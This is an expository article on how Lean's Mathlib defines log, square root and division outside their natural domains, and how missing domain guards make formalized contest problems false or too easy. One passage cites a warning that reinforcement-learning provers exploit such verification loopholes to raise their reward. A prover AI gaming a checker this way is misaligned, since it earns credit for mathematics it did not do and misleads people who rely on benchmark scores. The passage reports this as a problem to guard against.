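# Real logarithm, square root and real powers outside their natural domain in Lean's Mathlib

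## Why a Lean function has a value at every real number

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language down to the axioms. Its users have built Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that includes the real logarithm, the square root and powers with a real exponent. School mathematics leaves all three undefined for some real inputs. For example, no real number is the logarithm of −5 or the square root of −1. Mathlib gives these functions a value at every real number. This does not make any contradiction provable, but a formal statement can mean something its author did not intend. This is a particular risk with competition problems, because they often don't state a function's domain.

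### What the kernel certifies

Lean users rarely write out a proof in full. They call tactics, which are programs that perform steps such as simplifying an expression or rewriting it with a known identity, and Lean assembles the results into a single proof object. As Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, a small trusted component called the kernel then verifies that object, so Lean's soundness does not depend on bug-free tactics.

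Lean's kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement. Lean's reference manual therefore distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces a problem from its source to a reported score. Someone translates the informal problem into a Lean statement, a prover produces a proof, the kernel accepts or rejects it, and an evaluation program adds up the results. Only the kernel's check provides mathematical certainty. If the translation drops a condition, the kernel still checks the proof reliably, but the proof is of the wrong theorem.

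### From real to real

Every expression in Lean has a type, including functions. The natural number 2 has type ℕ and the real number 2, written `(2 : ℝ)`, has type ℝ, so they are different objects. The square root function, `Real.sqrt`, has type `ℝ → ℝ`, which means it must return a real number for every real input, including negative ones. A reply to Tiwari in *Division and Mod by 0*, a discussion of the closely related proof assistant Rocq, gives the same reason for how integer division behaves there. It explains that partially defined functions can't be constructed in Rocq, so division of type `Z → Z → Z` must also cover the case where the divisor is zero.

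Since −1 is a real number, `Real.sqrt (-1)` is a valid expression for some real number. A pocket calculator can show an error because it computes a result. Mathlib's square root is a mathematical definition rather than a procedure for producing decimals, so there is no evaluation step that could produce an error.

Mathlib's documentation gives the square root of a negative real number as 0. In *An introduction to the real numbers*, a set of Imperial College London course notes, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tells his students that for all he knows the value is 37, and that he has no need to find out because he only ever takes square roots of nonnegative reals. To show that such a definition is harmless, he asks them to consider a function f with f(x) = √x for x ≥ 0 and f(x) = 37 for x < 0. The function is strange, but nobody would think that defining it breaks mathematics.

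The *natural domain* of a function is the set of inputs on which ordinary mathematics defines it. For the square root this is the nonnegative reals, and for the logarithm it is the positive reals. A *total function* returns a value for every input of its type, and a *junk value* is a value it returns for an input outside its natural domain. Buzzard's f is total, and 37 is its junk value.

### Dividing by zero

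The simplest case is division, where Mathlib sets x/0 = 0 for every x. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, describes the same convention in Isabelle/HOL and the other proof assistants of the HOL family. Mathlib's documentation page *Division (semi)rings and (semi)fields* states the rule for inverses, 0⁻¹ = 0, and explains that it saves users from having to check that x ≠ 0 whenever they write x⁻¹.

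Some laws then hold for all real numbers. One is

(a + b)/c = a/c + b/c,

which appears in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Field.Basic* under the name `add_div`, with no hypothesis on c. Its proof takes one line. Dividing by c means multiplying by c⁻¹, and multiplication distributes over addition whatever number c⁻¹ happens to be. The argument would go through with 0⁻¹ = 37.

Zero is the only value of 0⁻¹ for which another law that Paulson lists, (a/b)(c/d) = (ac)/(bd), holds without conditions. If 0⁻¹ = v, then setting a = c = 1, b = 0 and d = 2 makes the left side v/2 and the right side v, so v must be 0. This is a good reason to prefer 0 to 37, and it explains why Mathlib's contributors speak of well-chosen junk values. In the discussion that Voss (2023) started with *Opaque junk values for partial functions*, Joseph Myers observed that for the square root, the logarithm and several other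 real functions, the junk value equals the real part of the principal value of the corresponding complex function. He also noted that lemmas need fewer hypotheses when junk values fit together in this way.

Some laws fail outside a function's natural domain no matter what value the function is given there. For example, x · x⁻¹ = 1 fails at x = 0 because 0 times anything is 0, so Mathlib states it with the hypothesis x ≠ 0.

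### Why no contradiction follows

Newcomers are often alarmed to learn that Lean divides by zero. Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, asked whether someone might accidentally divide by zero deep inside a long proof and have Lean accept it, since many joke proofs of 1 = 0 rely on such a step.

One joke proof that 2 = 1 starts with a = b = 1. Then (a − b)(a + b) = (a − b)b, since both sides are 0. Dividing both sides by a − b and cancelling gives a + b = b, or 2 = 1. Lean permits the division, and both sides become 0/0, which Lean defines as 0. The proof fails at the cancellation, because the lemma needed to replace (a − b)(a + b)/(a − b) with a + b requires a − b ≠ 0, and here a − b is 0. Bhavik Mehta told Boldt that all the usual proofs of 1 = 0 fail in this way, at a theorem about division that does not apply. He added that Lean will not accept an incorrect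 proof, though it may well accept a correct proof of a dubious statement.

After reading Buzzard's notes, Abramov (2025) asked in *Square root of -1 as a Real* what guarantees that Mathlib's contributors remembered to include such hypotheses for the square root. Where a law is false outside the natural domain, the guarantee comes from Lean's kernel, which checks every proof. For example, if √x · √x = x held for every real x, then the value c of `Real.sqrt (-1)` would satisfy c · c = −1, which no real number does. The general law is therefore false whatever junk value is chosen, and it cannot be proved. Mathlib's lemma `Real.mul_self_sqrt`, in *Square root of a real number*, therefore carries the hypothesis 0 ≤ x. Anyone who applies the lemma must first prove that x is nonnegative, a check that a mathematician would have expected the function itself to require.

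When a law is still true at the junk value, it needs no hypothesis to exclude that value, and Mathlib's custom is to leave the hypothesis out. To show Abramov how far this can go, Riccardo Brasca used a different definition, in which the square root of a negative x is √|x|. Then √(xy) = √x · √y holds for all real x and y, but so does the claim that some number other than 4 has square root 2, because √(−4) = 2. A mathematician would call that claim false, but it is true of the function as defined. The computer has no access to the function a person had in mind, so Brasca concluded that only a person can check whether the definition matches it.

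Logicians call a definition like x/0 = 0 conservative because it adds no new theorems that can be stated in the older vocabulary. Paulson concludes that a theorem that does not mention division is safe even if its proof divides by zero. One that does mention division is also true if readers interpret the symbol as Lean defines it, so the only difficulty is in how people read and write statements.

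### The alternative and its cost

Lean's type system could have handled this differently. The square root might have taken two arguments:

```lean
sqrt (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) : ℝ
```

The second argument, `hx`, is a proof that x is nonnegative. Nobody could write the square root of x without such a proof, so junk values would never arise. Paulson traces this old idea to AUTOMATH, the system of the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. *Adventures in Formalization 4* (Mario, 2015) quotes a message in which Dominic Mulligan says that the proof assistant Agda handles division this way and tries to infer the proof automatically.

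Mario Carneiro gave Abramov an example of what goes wrong in Lean when the square root function requires a proof that its argument is nonnegative. Suppose a goal contains `sqrt (x + y) h`, where `h` proves 0 ≤ x + y, and the user wants to change x + y to y + x. The ordinary rewriting tactic changes the first argument but not `h`, which is still a proof about x + y. The expression now requires a proof about y + x, so Lean rejects the step with the error "motive is not type correct". The workarounds are verbose, even though the two inequalities are trivially equivalent. With a total function, the user can rewrite freely under the root. Eric Wieser thought the example was weak because another tactic, `simp_rw`, can do this rewrite. Carneiro conceded that the problem is practical rather than theoretical, but said Lean users would keep running into it.

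Notation is a further obstacle, because √x and 1/x have no place for a proof, as Johan Commelin pointed out in the same exchange. Jireh Loreaux invited Boldt to write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) with `divp`, a version of division in Mathlib that accepts only an invertible denominator. The expression has three denominators, 3, 5 and 22/15, and each needs a proof that it is invertible. Mathlib also has a strict square root, `NNReal.sqrt`, which takes and returns nonnegative reals. Users cannot pass π to it directly, even though π is positive, because π has type ℝ.

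Other designs have drawbacks too. Division could return an option type, which holds either a number or a marker for "no value", but every later step would then need a case distinction. Voss suggested keeping the total function but hiding its junk value, so that nobody could prove equations such as 1 − 2 = 3 − 6 in the natural numbers (both sides are 0 there, because subtraction stops at zero). Gabriel Ebner replied that a hidden value is still a value of the right type, so (a/b)² + 1 > 0 stays provable even at b = 0. Hiding the value would also sacrifice the unconditional laws that made it useful.

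Reid Barton rejected this tradeoff in the thread that Voss began. He argued that people who write √x nearly always know why x is nonnegative, and that a function that required a proof of this would keep the fact available for automation later. He called the received wisdom of Mathlib simply wrong and did not expect it to change. His argument seems stronger for writing statements than for writing proofs. If the square root required a proof, someone who forgot a domain condition would get an error message as soon as they typed in the problem. Mathlib gave up that safeguard to make proofs smoother.

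### A competition problem as a theorem

Consider a short problem of the kind that appears in school contests: the real number x satisfies (x² − 5x + 6)/(x − 3) = 0; find x. The numerator factors as (x − 2)(x − 3), the value 3 would make the denominator vanish, and the answer is 2. A direct translation into Lean might read:

```lean
theorem find_x (x : ℝ)
    (h : (x ^ 2 - 5 * x + 6) / (x - 3) = 0) :
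    x = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The theorem has the standard layout, which *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati, 2025) explains with an example from physics. The keyword `theorem` and a name come first, followed by the variables with their types, here a single real x, and then the labelled hypotheses. The label `h` stands for a proof of the equation, which the prover may use. The goal follows the colon, and the proof follows `by`. `sorry` is a placeholder for an unwritten proof. Because a theorem has to assert something, the person who formalized the problem replaced the instruction "find x" with a goal that states the answer.

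The condition x ≠ 3 is also missing. A human reader infers it from the fraction, since writing a quotient implies that the denominator is not zero, but a fraction in Lean has no such implication. At x = 3 the numerator is 9 − 15 + 6 = 0, the denominator is 0, and 0/0 = 0 in Lean, so the theorem is false because hypothesis `h` holds while the goal becomes 3 = 2. The same problem would arise if x − 3 were not a factor of the numerator. With x² − 5x + 7 as the numerator, the quotient at 3 would be 1/0, which is also 0. In Lean a/b = 0 means that a = 0 or b = 0, and Boldt remarked that the second possibility does not occur to a mathematician.

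One more hypothesis repairs the statement:

```lean
theorem find_x_guarded (x : ℝ) (hx : x ≠ 3)
    (h : (x ^ 2 - 5 * x + 6) / (x - 3) = 0) :
    x = 2 := by
  sorry
```

A condition like `hx`, which keeps an argument inside the natural domain, is called a *guard*. A formal statement is *unguarded* if it lacks a guard that is implicit in the informal problem. When log x appears in a contest problem, the reader understands that x is positive, but in Mathlib, `Real.log x` in a hypothesis gives no information about the sign of x. The choice of type can also lose a condition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a problem about all positive integers n, which also covers n = 0 when formalized with `n : ℕ`, unless the guard `0 < n` is added.

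Experienced formalizers sometimes add conditions that turn out to be unnecessary. The Riemann zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics. James Hanson told Boldt that Lean's convention 1/0 = 0 gives it the value ½(γ − log 4π) there, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. If this value were 0, a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that didn't exclude s = 1 would be false even if the hypothesis itself were true. Because the value isn't 0, the condition s ≠ 1 is unnecessary, but Mathlib's version includes it anyway.

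When a developer trains or scores provers by whether the kernel accepts their proofs, no prover can get credit for a false statement such as `find_x`, and a prover gets full credit for less mathematics when a missing condition makes a statement easier. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found both effects in measured scores. They warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards accepted proofs, will exploit any loophole in the verification that raises the reward.

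## The real logarithm at zero and on negative numbers

The natural domain of the fraction in `find_x` excludes only x = 3, while that of the real logarithm excludes 0 and every negative number. Mathlib does not assign the value 0 to all of these inputs. For example, its logarithm of −5 equals its logarithm of 5, which is about 1.609. A reader who assumes that Lean's junk values are always 0 will get Mathlib's logarithm wrong at every negative number except −1.

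### The definition

The exponential function is strictly increasing and takes each positive real value exactly once. Every positive y therefore has exactly one natural logarithm, the real number u with exp u = y. Mathlib's *Real logarithm* extends this inverse to all real numbers with a case distinction. In simplified notation, with `expInverse` standing for the inverse of exp on the positive reals, it reads:

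```lean
Real.log x = if x = 0 then 0 else expInverse |x|
```

The inner function `expInverse` takes a real number together with a proof that the number is positive. In the `else` case, x is not 0, so |x| is positive. The definition of `Real.log` includes the proof of this, so people who use `Real.log` never see it.

For positive x, `Real.log x` is the ordinary logarithm. For negative x it is log |x|, so log(−1) = log 1 = 0 and log(−1/2) = log(1/2) ≈ −0.693. At 0 the value is 0. The graph consists of the usual logarithm curve, its mirror image in the vertical axis, and a single point at the origin. Both branches fall towards −∞ near 0 (at ±0.001 the value is about −6.908), so the function is discontinuous at 0, and no other real value for log 0 would make it continuous there.

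For nonzero x, Mathlib defines log x as the real number whose exponential is |x|, so exp(log x) = |x|. This equals x when x is positive and −x when x is negative, so exp(log(−5)) = 5. The equation exp(log x) = |x| fails at 0, because log 0 = 0 and therefore exp(log 0) = 1. Since exp x is always positive, log(exp x) = x for every real x.

If log x = 0 and x is not 0, the same identity gives |x| = exp 0 = 1. So log x = 0 exactly when x is 0, 1 or −1, which is Mathlib's lemma `Real.log_eq_zero`. For any nonzero c, the equation log x = c has exactly two solutions, exp c and −exp c. The negative one is a *spurious solution*, a number that satisfies the formal equation only because of a junk value.

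The logarithm's extra zeros, at 0 and −1, are easy to overlook. Lahfa (2021), in *real.log_ne_zero_iff?*, proposed a lemma that for positive x, log x ≠ 0 exactly when x ≠ 1. Johan Commelin asked in reply whether it was true, and what log(−1) was. The lemma is true, but only because Lahfa included the hypothesis 0 < x, which rules out both extra zeros.

### What each law requires

The table groups the main lemmas by their hypotheses and shows whether each law holds for an input outside the natural domain. In Mathlib all the names begin with `Real.`, and "abs x" means |x|.

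| Hypothesis | Lemma | Law | Outside the natural domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | `log_pow` | log(xⁿ) = n · log x for natural n | x = −3, n = 2: both sides are log 9 |
| none | `log_inv` | log(x⁻¹) = −log x | x = 0: both sides are 0 |
| none | `log_abs` | log(abs x) = log x | x = −5: both sides are log 5 |
| x ≠ 0 and y ≠ 0 | `log_mul` | log(xy) = log x + log y | x = 0, y = 5: the left side is 0, the right side log 5 |
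| x ≠ 0 and y ≠ 0 | `log_div` | log(x/y) = log x − log y | x = 5, y = 0: the left side is 0, the right side log 5 |
| 0 < x | `exp_log` | exp(log x) = x | x = −5: the left side is 5 |
| 0 < x | `log_le_log` | if x ≤ y then log x ≤ log y | x = −5, y = 1: log(−5) ≈ 1.609, but log 1 = 0 |
| 0 ≤ x | `log_sqrt` | log √x = (log x)/2 | x = −4: the left side is log 0 = 0, the right side log 2 |

Mathlib's lemmas that have no hypotheses explain the choice of 0 for log 0. Let v be the value of log 0. Since 0⁻¹ = 0 in Mathlib, the law for inverses gives v = −v, and the power law with n = 2 gives v = 2v. Either equation forces v to be 0. This value also lets Mathlib state log(x/x) = 0 for every real x. A comment in the library explains that the law holds at x = 0 because of the junk values 0/0 = 0 and log 0 = 0.

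The power law can mislead people who know school algebra. Students learn not to replace log(x²) with 2 log x unless x is positive, because at x = −3 the first expression is defined and the second is not. In Mathlib the two are equal for every real x, so either can replace the other in a formal proof. But a formalized contest problem then loses the distinction that the original may have been meant to test.

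The product law fails at 0 whatever the value of log 0. With x = 0, y = 5 and log 0 = v, it becomes v = v + log 5, which is false for every v. The law exp(log x) = x must also fail for x ≤ 0, because exp takes only positive values. The failure of `log_sqrt`, by contrast, depends on Mathlib defining the square root of −4 as 0. The law would hold for all real x if the square root of a negative x were defined as √|x|, the alternative that Brasca showed Abramov.

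Several comparison lemmas hold at zero only because log 0 is 0. Mathlib's equivalence between 0 < log x and 1 < x requires 0 ≤ x, and it holds at x = 0 because both statements are false there. The equivalence between log x < 0 and x < 1 requires 0 < x, since 0 is less than 1 but log 0 is not negative. Both equivalences can fail for negative numbers. For example, log(−5) is positive, although −5 is less than 1.

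Some equivalences that hold for positive x hold in only one direction for arbitrary real x. For every real x, log x ≤ y implies x ≤ exp y, because exp y is positive and therefore greater than any x ≤ 0. The hypothesis log x ≤ y does not imply that x is positive, however. The converse needs 0 < x. For instance, −5 ≤ exp 0, but log(−5) is greater than 0.

For a finite set of factors, Mathlib's rule that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms requires only that each factor be nonzero. The version for possibly infinite families, `log_finprod`, requires each factor to be positive, and nonzero factors would not be enough. The product in this version multiplies the factors if only finitely many of them differ from 1, and otherwise returns 1 as a junk value. If one factor is 2 and infinitely many are −1, the product is therefore 1, and its logarithm is 0. But log(−1) = 0, so the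 sum of the logarithms has only one nonzero term and equals log 2.

Facts like these bothered Baliuka (2023), who observed in *Proofs about garbage values?* that they lead to many "theorems" that are not true in mathematics. Baliuka saw two ways to cope. One was to accept that `Real.log` is not the mathematician's logarithm and make every theorem as general as possible. The other was to pretend that it is and avoid the bad inputs, which Baliuka thought would be very hard to maintain. Mathlib's lemmas and automation follow the first approach.

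The `positivity` tactic tries to prove that an expression is positive, nonnegative or nonzero. Mathlib extends it with the rule that the logarithm of an integer is nonnegative. The rule is correct because an integer n is either 0, where log n = 0, or satisfies |n| ≥ 1, where log n = log |n| ≥ 0. In ordinary mathematics, the claim would be meaningless for n = −3. Another extension handles explicit rational numbers and includes a lemma that the logarithm of any rational below −1 is positive. If a formalizer writes log n for an integer n and forgets to require n > 0, `positivity` can still prove 0 ≤ log n, and the missing hypothesis causes no error.

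### The 2020 change on negative numbers

Until the spring of 2020, Mathlib's logarithm was 0 at every negative number. On 28 April of that year, Gouezel (2020), in *definition of real log*, asked the other contributors whether log |x| would be better, a question he called controversial. He argued that with log |x|, the law log(xy) = log x + log y would hold for all nonzero x and y, and the derivative of the logarithm would be 1/x everywhere except at 0. Both results would be easier to apply, because it is often easier to prove that a number is nonzero than that it is positive.

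Under the old convention, the product law failed for negative numbers. For example, log((−2)(−3)) = log 6 ≈ 1.792, but log(−2) + log(−3) was 0. The power law also failed, since log((−3)²) = log 9 but 2 · log(−3) was 0.

Gouezel's formula is the only way to extend the logarithm to negative numbers so that the product law holds for all nonzero numbers. Applying the law to (−1)(−1) = 1 gives 2 · log(−1) = log 1 = 0, so log(−1) must be 0. Applying it to −x = (−1) · x then gives log(−x) = log x.

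For negative x, the new function is log(−x), so by the chain rule its derivative is (−1)/(−x) = 1/x, the same formula as for positive x. The old function was constant there, so its derivative was 0.

The replies were friendly, and Morrison pointed out that the new value would equal the real part of the complex logarithm, a pattern Myers later noted for several functions. Mathlib's *The complex log function* chooses the logarithm whose imaginary part is greater than −π and at most π, so the complex logarithm of −5 is log 5 + πi, with real part log 5. The complex logarithm of a product is not always the sum of the logarithms. Since (−1)(−1) = 1, that law would require 2πi to equal 0, so Mathlib states it with an extra condition on the angles of the two numbers. The real logarithm satisfies the law without this condition because taking real parts removes the discrepancy.

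Buzzard answered that this no longer bothered him, and asked whether log |x| wasn't useful anyway as the indefinite integral of 1/x. He also remembered an earlier complaint from a contributor named Chris that exp(log x) at a junk input came out as 1 instead of the traditional 0. Gouezel's proposal fixes this for negative x, where exp(log x) becomes |x|, but it cannot do so at 0, because no real number has exponential 0.

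Commelin called the proposal a great idea. He noted that people often write ln x in ordinary mathematics when they mean ln |x|, and only correct it later. Mario Carneiro agreed, citing the use of ln |x| in introductory calculus and the link with the complex logarithm. He was less sure that the square root should be treated the same way.

Nobody in the thread objected, and contributors made the change. Mathlib's documentation for Lean 3, the version in use at the time, gives the new value. The current documentation still justifies this "unconventional extension" with the two reasons from Gouezel's message.

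The discussion was about proving theorems, and nobody raised the effect on translated problems. Under the old convention, log x = 2 had one real solution, because a junk value of 0 could never equal 2. It now has two, exp 2 and −exp 2. Likewise, 0 < log x no longer implies 1 < x. Other unguarded statements improved, such as log x = 0, which used to hold at 1 and at every x ≤ 0 and now holds only at −1, 0 and 1. The new convention gives some problems fewer spurious solutions and others more, so translated problems still need a guard such as 0 < x.

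### Logarithms to another base

In May 2021 Lean's library still had no logarithm to an arbitrary base. Zheng (2021), in *real.log in other base*, wanted a way to express exercises such as "the logarithm of 5⁴ to base 5² is 2". Carneiro replied that it was not hard to define one as log x divided by log b. Mathlib's *Real logarithm base b* now defines `Real.logb` this way, with the base as the first argument. Zheng's exercise becomes `logb (5^2) (5^4) = 2`, which is true because the quotient is 4 log 5 divided by 2 log 5.

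Because `logb` is a quotient of two logarithms, both the argument and the base can be outside the natural domain. Negating the argument still doesn't change the result, so logb 2 (−8) = logb 2 8 = 3. If the base is 0, 1 or −1, then log b = 0, so the denominator is 0 and the result is 0 for every x. In general, logb b x = 0 exactly when at least one of b and x is 0, 1 or −1.

A negative base other than −1 behaves like its absolute value, so base −2 gives the same logarithms as base 2. Raising a negative base to the resulting logarithm therefore does not always give back the original number. For example, logb (−2) 4 is 2 and (−2)² is 4, but logb (−2) 8 is 3 and (−2)³ is −8. This can affect contest problems that ask for an unknown base, since logb x 9 = 2 is true in Mathlib at x = −3 as well as at x = 3.

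Of two identities that contestants use all the time, only the second needs a hypothesis in Mathlib. The first says that log_a b is the reciprocal of log_b a, and it always holds because inverting a quotient swaps its numerator and denominator even when one of them is 0. The second is the chain rule log_a b · log_b c = log_a c, which cancels log b, so Mathlib requires that b is not 0, 1 or −1. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 8, the left side is 0 · 0 = 0 and the right side is 3.

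To recover x by raising b to the power logb b x, a user must prove that b is positive and different from 1, and that x is positive. If x is only assumed to be nonzero, the result is |x|, as with exp.

Some laws in Mathlib hold even without their stated hypotheses. A 2024 version of the file stated the power law for `logb`, logb b (xᵏ) = k · logb b x, with the condition 0 < x, but the law holds for all real x and b. Dividing both sides of the unconditional `log_pow` by log b proves this. Computing both sides of a statement at the junk values is safer than relying on the hypotheses of the nearest lemma to tell whether a missing hypothesis changes the statement.

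### Logarithms in other proof assistants

A statement about logarithms can be true in one proof assistant and false in another. In Rocq's *Stdlib.Reals.Rpower*, `ln` returns the usual logarithm if x is positive and 0 otherwise, a convention that Mathlib abandoned. The claim that ln x = 2 implies x = exp 2 for every real x is therefore true in Rocq but false in Lean. The claim that ln x = 0 implies x = 1 is false in both, but −5 is a counterexample only in Rocq.

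Rocq's product and power laws require positive arguments, as they must under this convention. Its law for inverses, ln(1/x) = −ln x, has the same hypothesis even though it isn't needed for negative x, where both sides are 0. Similarly, according to a note in the file about real powers, if a lemma fails for integer powers of a negative number, Rocq's library states it only for positive bases, even where the default value makes it true. Mathlib usually includes the cases that are true only because of the default value.

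Isabelle/HOL adopted Mathlib's convention four years after Mathlib did. Paulson (2024) announced in *totalisation of ln* that the real-valued logarithms now satisfy ln(−x) = ln x and that many related theorems had become unconditional. To support older proofs, he kept versions of the product and quotient laws for positive arguments, named `ln_mult_pos` and `ln_divide_pos`. The announcement gives the value at zero as "ln(0) = x", which is evidently a slip, because Isabelle's source file contains the lemma ln 0 = 0.

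The source file also shows that Isabelle's simplifier at first rewrote ln(−x) to ln x automatically. A later revision turned this off, so users now have to request the rewrite. Mathlib's simplifier applies the corresponding lemma, `log_neg_eq_log`, automatically, so a minus sign inside a logarithm can disappear in the middle of a Lean proof.

A logarithm can also be total without anyone choosing its junk values. *Theory Log* (Fleuriot 2021), a separate Isabelle development, defines the logarithm of x to base a as "the y" for which a^y = x. Isabelle's operator for "the y such that" returns the unique such y if there is one, and an unspecified real number otherwise. The logarithm of −1 to base 2 then exists, but nobody can prove that it is 0 or that it isn't. This prevents proofs that rely on a particular junk value, but it also rules out unconditional lemmas such as log(−x) = log x.

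Metamath, a proof system based on set theory, can leave 0 out of the logarithm's domain. Chapman (2008), in *df-log*, defines the complex logarithm as the inverse of the exponential function restricted to the strip of numbers whose imaginary part is greater than −π and at most π. Its domain excludes 0 because exp never takes that value. On negative numbers, the logarithm is complex.

Metamath also has a library for intuitionistic logic, which does not assume the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false. For that library, Kingdon (2024), in *df-relog*, defines logarithms only on the positive reals and explains that definitions for complex numbers tend to rely on excluded middle. Mathlib's definition also relies on it, because its first step depends on whether x = 0, which no general procedure can decide for a real number. Lean accepts the definition because Mathlib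 uses classical logic, and the definition is marked `noncomputable`.

### A logarithm that is minus infinity at zero

Mathlib has a second logarithm, `ENNReal.log`, that avoids most of these compromises. *Extended nonnegative real logarithm* defines it on the nonnegative reals and ∞, with values in the reals, −∞ and ∞. The definition sets log 0 = −∞ and log ∞ = ∞, matching the limits of the usual logarithm.

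The product law then holds with no hypotheses. It fails for `Real.log` at zero, but here log(0 · 5) and log 0 + log 5 are both −∞. The only delicate case is 0 · ∞, where both sides are again −∞ because Mathlib sets 0 · ∞ = 0 and −∞ + ∞ = −∞. The function is also strictly increasing on its whole domain, so log x ≤ log y exactly when x ≤ y, and log x = 0 exactly when x = 1.

The improvement comes from the types, because the input type excludes negative numbers and the output type includes −∞. But some familiar rules of arithmetic fail for −∞. For instance, −∞ + 1 = −∞ + 2, so one cannot cancel −∞ from both sides of an equation.

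Most contest problems use a real variable x, which must first be converted with `ENNReal.ofReal`, a function that sends every negative number to 0. According to a lemma in a later version of the file, Mathlib's extended logarithm of the converted x is −∞ when x ≤ 0 and `Real.log x` otherwise, so it equals 2 only at x = exp 2. The inequality requiring this logarithm to be at most 2 still needs the guard 0 < x, because it holds for every x ≤ 0.

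## The real square root of a negative number

Mathlib's logarithm has the same value at x and −x, so its value doesn't determine the sign of x. Mathlib's square root is 0 at every negative number and positive at every positive one. The equation √x = 2 therefore implies that x is positive, even without a hypothesis about the sign of x, but the inequality √x ≤ 2 holds for every negative x, including −1000.

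### The two-step definition

Mathlib starts with the type ℝ≥0 of nonnegative real numbers. On this type, squaring is strictly increasing and takes every value exactly once, so it has an inverse, `NNReal.sqrt`. The real square root converts its input to this type and then applies the inverse:

```lean
Real.sqrt x = NNReal.sqrt (Real.toNNReal x)
```

The function `Real.toNNReal` sends x to max(x, 0). For x = −4 it returns 0, whose square root is 0. Lean then converts this square root back to an ordinary real number. The graph of `Real.sqrt` runs along the horizontal axis up to the origin and continues as the usual square root curve.

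Laws such as √x · √x = x need no hypotheses on ℝ≥0, because the type contains no negative numbers. Abramov had asked where in the definition of the real square root the need for nonnegativity was. In Mathlib's proof of `mul_self_sqrt`, it arises in the last step. Unfolding the definition turns √x · √x into the product of `NNReal.sqrt (Real.toNNReal x)` with itself, and the law for nonnegative reals reduces this to `Real.toNNReal x`. Replacing that with x requires a proof that 0 ≤ x, since the two differ for negative x. Without this last step, the result is (√x)² = max(x, 0), which holds for every real x and is called `sq_sqrt'` in Mathlib.

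In Lean, `√x ^ 2` means (√x)². The square root of x² needs parentheses, as in `√(x ^ 2)`. At x = −3, `√x ^ 2` is 0 and `√(x ^ 2)` is 3. The law √(x²) = |x| holds for all real x in Mathlib, as it does in ordinary mathematics, because x² is never negative.

Inverses are less intuitive, since Lean parses `√x⁻¹` as √(x⁻¹). When Kudryashov (2023) asked in *Complex.sqrt* which reading people expected, Yaël Dillies answered (√x)⁻¹. The two expressions are equal for every real x by Mathlib's lemma `sqrt_inv`, and both are 0 for negative x.

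### When a root equals a given number

The lemma `sqrt_eq_cases` describes the function completely. For all real x and y, √x = y holds exactly when one of these is true:

- y · y = x and 0 ≤ y
- x < 0 and y = 0

The upper line is the ordinary definition of a square root, and the lower line adds the junk value. For y = 0, the ordinary case gives x = 0 and the junk case gives every x < 0. So √x = 0 exactly when x ≤ 0, which Mathlib states as `sqrt_eq_zero'`. The lemma `sqrt_eq_zero` assumes 0 ≤ x and gives the familiar result that √x = 0 exactly when x = 0.

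For positive y the junk case is impossible, so √x = y exactly when y · y = x. Mathlib's lemma `sqrt_eq_iff_mul_self_eq_of_pos` states this, and it assumes 0 < y but places no condition on x. For negative y both cases are impossible, so √x = −2, for example, has no solution, just as in ordinary mathematics.

### Laws with and without hypotheses

The real square root is continuous everywhere, because both steps of its definition are continuous. By Mathlib's lemma `Continuous.sqrt`, √(f(x)) is continuous whenever f is, even if f takes negative values. For example, √(x − 3) is continuous on the whole real line in Mathlib, though its natural domain is x ≥ 3.

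The function is also weakly increasing, meaning that x ≤ y implies √x ≤ √y for all real x and y. It is not strictly increasing, since −4 < −1 but both have square root 0. To conclude √x < √y from x < y, a user needs x to be nonnegative or y to be positive. To conclude x = y from √x = √y, Mathlib requires both numbers to be nonnegative. One is not enough, because √0 = √(−1).

The law x/√x = √x also holds for every real x in Mathlib, though in ordinary mathematics it makes sense only for positive x. At x = −4, the left side is −4/0, which Mathlib defines as 0, and the right side is also 0.

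The product law √(xy) = √x · √y fails when both factors are negative. With x = y = −1, the left side is √1 = 1 and the right side is 0 · 0 = 0. Buzzard's course notes state the law for two nonnegative factors, but Mathlib's `sqrt_mul` requires only x to be nonnegative, and `sqrt_mul'` requires only y to be. One nonnegative factor is enough because, if the other is negative, xy ≤ 0 and both sides are 0. The quotient law has the same two versions.

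Mathlib's `sqrt_prod` states that the square root of a finite product equals the product of the square roots if every factor is nonnegative. This condition is stronger than necessary. If an odd number of factors are negative, the product is at most 0 and both sides of the equation are 0. The equation fails only if no factor is 0 and the number of negative factors is even and at least two.

Mathlib proves the inequality √(1 + x) ≤ 1 + x/2 for x ≥ −1, but it holds for all x ≥ −2. Between −2 and −1, the left side is 0 and the right side is nonnegative. The inequality fails at x = −3, where the left side is 0 and the right side is −1/2.

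Some inequalities do need all their hypotheses. One form of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that for nonnegative a, b, c and d,

√a · √c + √b · √d ≤ √(a + b) · √(c + d).

If a = c = d = 1 and b = −1, the left side is 1 + 0 = 1 and the right side is √0 · √2 = 0. A formal version of a contest problem based on this inequality would be false if it omitted the condition b ≥ 0.

### Which conditions guard themselves

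Since √x = 0 for every negative x, a condition that involves x only through √x holds either for all negative x or for none. Replacing √x with 0 shows which. For example, √x = 2 holds for no negative x, because 0 = 2 is false, so it needs no separate assumption that x ≥ 0. But since 0 ≤ 2 is true, √x ≤ 2 holds for every negative x.

| Condition | Solutions in ordinary mathematics | Solutions in Mathlib |
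|---|---|---|
| √x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 4 |
| √x ≥ 2 | x ≥ 4 | x ≥ 4 |
| √x ≠ 0 | x > 0 | x > 0 |
| √x = 0 | x = 0 | x ≤ 0 |
| √x ≤ 2 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 | x ≤ 4 |
| √x ≠ 2 | x ≥ 0 and x ≠ 4 | x ≠ 4 |

Each of the first three conditions rules out negative x, because it implies that √x is positive, and Mathlib's lemma `sqrt_pos` says that 0 < √x exactly when 0 < x. For upper bounds, `sqrt_le_left` says that if y ≥ 0, then √x ≤ y exactly when x ≤ y². A student would also write 0 ≤ x, but in Mathlib √x ≤ y does not imply this.

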